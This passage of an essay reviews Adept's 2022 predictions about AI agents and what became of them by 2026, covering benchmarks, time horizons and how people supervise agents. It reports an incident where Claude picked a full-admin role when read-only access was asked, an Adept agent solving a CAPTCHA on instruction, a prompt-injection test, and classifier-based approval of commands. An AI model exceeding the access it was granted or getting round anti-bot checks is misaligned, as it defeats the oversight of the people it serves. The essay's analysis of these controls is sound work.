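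The supervisors Luan described were also people who already did the job by hand, so they could recognise bad work. This is Adept's best answer to Romero, but it covers experienced workers rather than the beginners in the 2022 predictions. It may also stop holding for experienced workers, because Luan expected that most people would eventually have no need to open the underlying programs, and that agents might show them only the information relevant to their goal. Supervisors would then depend on the agent to tell them what it had done.

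Luan gave two reasons why Adept would always be an "augmentation company", one that helps workers do their jobs instead of replacing them. The first was a matter of principle. He said he was less excited about warehouse robots because they sounded more like a way of replacing workers. The second was that keeping people involved produces useful training data. When a company gives its agent tasks that are slightly too hard for it, the agent can learn to do them from people's oversight, clarifications and feedback. McDonnell had predicted in 2022 that successful startups would be built around this kind of feedback loop.

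The need for training data is a good reason to keep people on tasks that the agent can't yet do. This reason weakens as the agent learns, because the thousandth correct invoice provides less useful data than the first few wrong ones. By then, the cost of supervision is a reason to remove the person. Chan and colleagues had argued that companies would profit from more agentic systems partly because these need less human intervention. Latent Space's introduction to the interview put an "AI Employee" at the top of Adept's levels of abstraction, with "AI enabled employees" as the way to get there. Once an agent has mastered a task, the only one of Luan's reasons that still applies for keeping a person on it is his first, principle.

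## What became of Adept, its predictions and supervised agents, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024, Amazon hired Luan and most of Adept's staff and licensed the company's technology.

### From Adept to Amazon

Adept had begun losing founders soon after the ACT-1 preview. Vaswani and Parmar left in late 2022 to start Essential AI, which also planned to build Transformer-based agents for business, according to Garfinkle and Goldman's *AI startup Adept has been in talks with Microsoft, sources say* (2024). Adept raised another $350 million in March 2023, at a valuation Forbes put at $1 billion or more. But it struggled to win major customers, and by spring 2024 it was reportedly discussing deals with Meta and Microsoft.

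GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that four other co-founders went to Amazon with Luan. LinkedIn listed about 100 Adept employees at the time, and Amazon said around 20 would stay. The licence was non-exclusive, so Adept could keep using its own models. Adept said that building both general intelligence and a business product would have meant devoting much of its attention to fundraising. This is plausible, since Adept was training large models and had few paying customers.

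The smaller Adept gave its customers tighter control over the agent. In August 2024 it described the Adept Workflow Language, a cut-down form of JavaScript, in a post that 4o4 AI summarises. If a customer writes *click("Compose")*, the model finds that button on the screen and returns its coordinates. The *act()* command takes an instruction in plain English and lets the agent plan its own steps. A workflow made only of clicks keeps the agent "on rails", while one written in plain English adapts better when a website changes. ACT-1's user, by contrast, was supposed to type a request and leave the rest to the model.

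At Amazon, Luan led the AGI Lab, which the company set up in December 2024. Its first major release, in March 2025, was Nova Act, a model and toolkit for building browser agents. Luan left in February 2026. By then, three of the four co-founders who had come with him had also left, according to GeekWire. On 22 July Amazon cut jobs across its AGI group, as Bensinger (2026) reported for Reuters in *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group*. Amazon then confirmed to GeekWire that it was closing the group's San Francisco site, where the lab had about 80 people at its peak. Amazon continued its research on frontier models under Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist, and kept selling Nova Act.

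In his farewell post, Luan wrote that Adept's technology and people "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". GeekWire's account supports a smaller claim, that two co-founders had become research scientists at Meta and a former Adept employee still led the training of agent models at Amazon, which also held the licence. None of this shows that ACT-1 led to the agents OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and work at DeepMind and OpenAI before September 2022 suggests that they would have built agents anyway.

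### The safety commitments after 2022

Adept released its software more or less in stages. It gave enterprise customers access first, and in November 2023 it began admitting the public to Workflows "on a rolling basis". It did not say what kind of problem would make it slow or stop the release.

"Above 95%" is the only reliability figure in Adept's posts about its agent products, and the August 2024 post gave no error rates. None of the twelve titles in Adept's blog index announces a safety evaluation or a deployment policy. The closest is a notice from May 2024 that the company had met SOC 2 Type 1, a standard for protecting customers' data. Meeting that standard does not show that an agent will avoid mistakes such as emailing the wrong person. Adept may have given its customers more information privately.

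One example in the August 2024 post fits badly with the promise to combat misuse. The agent looked up a contractor's licence in a state database and solved a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out, "because it was instructed to do so". Looking up a licence is harmless, but a spammer could also use an agent that solves CAPTCHAs on request. OpenAI's Operator, released five months later, left CAPTCHAs for the user to solve.

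By then most of the people who had made the 2022 commitments no longer worked at Adept. Amazon's staff memo about the deal, which GeekWire printed in full, lists the models, agent technology and datasets that Amazon was licensing but does not mention safety.

### The four predictions

Adept expected its predictions to come true in "a few years", and four have passed. Its prediction about scientific breakthroughs, which looked the most extravagant, has held up well in mathematics and physics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes before their release in November 2026. In 30 hours, they also turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model with helping to solve long-standing problems in mathematics.

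Adept, however, predicted faster progress in "all fields" and named drug design. Success in mathematics is weak evidence about medicine, because a drug has to go through laboratory work and clinical trials, while a proof only has to be checked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

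The prediction that beginners would become power users "regardless of expertise" is half right. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people using Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A model read each transcript, rated how well the user understood the task, and judged whether the session had succeeded. "Verified" success also required hard evidence, such as passing tests.

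Training in programming made little difference. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Knowledge of the subject mattered more. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert in this sense. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least an intermediate grasp. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

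The ratings are somewhat circular, because a user whose session goes badly may look like a novice in the transcript. Still, the result fits Romero's objection that people who don't understand a task are poorly equipped to supervise it. It also improves on his account, because people seem to need to understand the job but not the tool.

That should also mean less reading of manuals, as Adept predicted. In the same sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. People now get many answers from the model that they used to look up in documentation. But manuals for people have survived, and Adept had to write one itself, *Tips for the Advanced Editor*, which teaches customers how to use its workflow language.

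Graphical interfaces are not yet as archaic as landline phones. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so some people do now work mostly by typing requests. The Decoder's headline *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes how uneven this was in early 2026. Adept's claim was about most interaction with computers, which evidence from programmers can't establish. Graphical interfaces also have a new use, because many agents work by clicking the same buttons as people.

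### How well agents use a computer

OSWorld, a benchmark by Xie and colleagues, tests this kind of work directly. Each task starts on a virtual computer in a prepared state, the agent works through the screen, mouse and keyboard, and a script checks the result. In 2024 people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%.

Agents have since passed the 2024 human score. By August 2026 the top agent had reached 90.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% using only the graphical interface. The corrections make the comparison inexact, but they can't account for a rise of this size.

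High benchmark scores may still not carry over to live websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue et al., 2025) tested web agents on 300 tasks across 136 real sites. Developers had reported success rates near 90% on an older benchmark, partly because a simple web search could solve many of its tasks. Operator completed 61% of the new tasks, and several other agents did no better than a simple one from early 2024. Those agents are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Easy tasks were also a problem in OSWorld.

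*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) describes the tasks in the first version as "mostly short and narrow" and replaces them with 108 complete professional workflows that run across several programs. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, which tracks published results, lists one run of Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% when agents get credit for the parts they complete and 41.7% when only a fully correct result counts. Anthropic changed some tasks and grading for that run, so neither score is comparable with other systems' results, but the gap between the two shows that the model usually did most of the job and left something wrong or unfinished.

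This kind of failure is awkward for a supervisor, because a task that is four-fifths right takes longer to check than one that has obviously failed. It also raises the cost. Simular, which helped create the benchmark, reported that its agent Sai fully completed 28.25% of tasks at $15.70 per attempt. That is about $56 per completed task, excluding the cost of having someone check which tasks were completed.

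Some OSWorld 2.0 tasks require the agent to ask a user for information or permission, but a model plays the user. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports experiments in which the same model played both the agent and the user. As tests of supervision, these tasks can show whether an agent asks, but not whether a busy person would notice that the request was a bad idea.

### Who approves the agent's actions

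Besides asking for confirmation, Operator handed the browser over to its user when it needed a password or payment details. Claude Code was stricter at first. By default, it asked before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

As users gained experience with agents, they became more likely to let them run without approving each step. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of real Claude Code sessions, and The Decoder reported the main numbers. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interpreted this as a change in how they supervised the agent, from approving everything in advance to stepping in when something went wrong.

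This is a reasonable reading, but an interruption rate reflects only the problems that somebody noticed. Anthropic also cautioned that some users may simply have been adjusting a cautious default to suit themselves (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026, as reposted by The Greek Courier).

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 paid testers that measured how often people approve dangerous commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

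Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, approves commands instead of a person. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. On these figures, having a person approve every command after the classifier adds almost nothing.

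Real users would probably do better than the testers, who were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Even so, its records from ordinary use are consistent with the test results. Users approve 97% of permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people evidently think more about a plan than about one more command in a long series. A product that asks users to approve fewer, larger decisions might get better supervision from the same person.

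Anthropic instead moved approvals from the user to a classifier. In August 2026 it made this auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks an action, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

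OpenAI offers something similar for its coding agent, Codex. Osmani explains in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that the Auto-review setting leaves final approval to a separate reviewer agent.

In one incident inside Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and the classifier detected that Claude had instead chosen a role with full administrative control. The request was harmless and Claude was trying to carry it out, so the error is close to what Adept meant in 2022 by misalignment with user preferences.

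Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, which the ACT-1 post had left out. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The result reflects the models more than the reviewers, because only 0.09% of attacks worked on Claude models with no reviewer. The test excluded the safeguards in each company's browser extension, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

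In all these arrangements a person can still watch the agent and stop it, but the agent can now continue when nobody is watching.

### Why longer tasks are harder to watch

METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. On METR's original chart, this "time horizon" doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America. Anthropic's February 2026 study, as reposted by The Greek Courier, cited a METR figure of five hours. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

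The exact horizon is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons themselves off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For example, a measured horizon of 24 hours could be anywhere from about 10 to 55 hours.

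The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and the agent usually finishes sooner. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reported about 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who watched Astra the whole time would spend around 40% as long as a person takes to do the median task. They would lose much of the benefit of delegating and would have to follow the work at more than twice human speed. Most people will do something else and come back at the end, when they may have to judge many hours' worth of work at once.

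CFA UK's summary *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest Claude Code runs last over 45 minutes without stopping, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. A single request typically leads to about ten actions, and sometimes more than a hundred.

The tasks agents can handle in ordinary companies may be much shorter than METR's figures imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If agents can reliably handle only short pieces of real work, a long assignment is more likely to contain a mistake that a supervisor has to find.

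Automatic checks help less with matters of judgment, where the models are also weaker. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its own staff scored the designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America.
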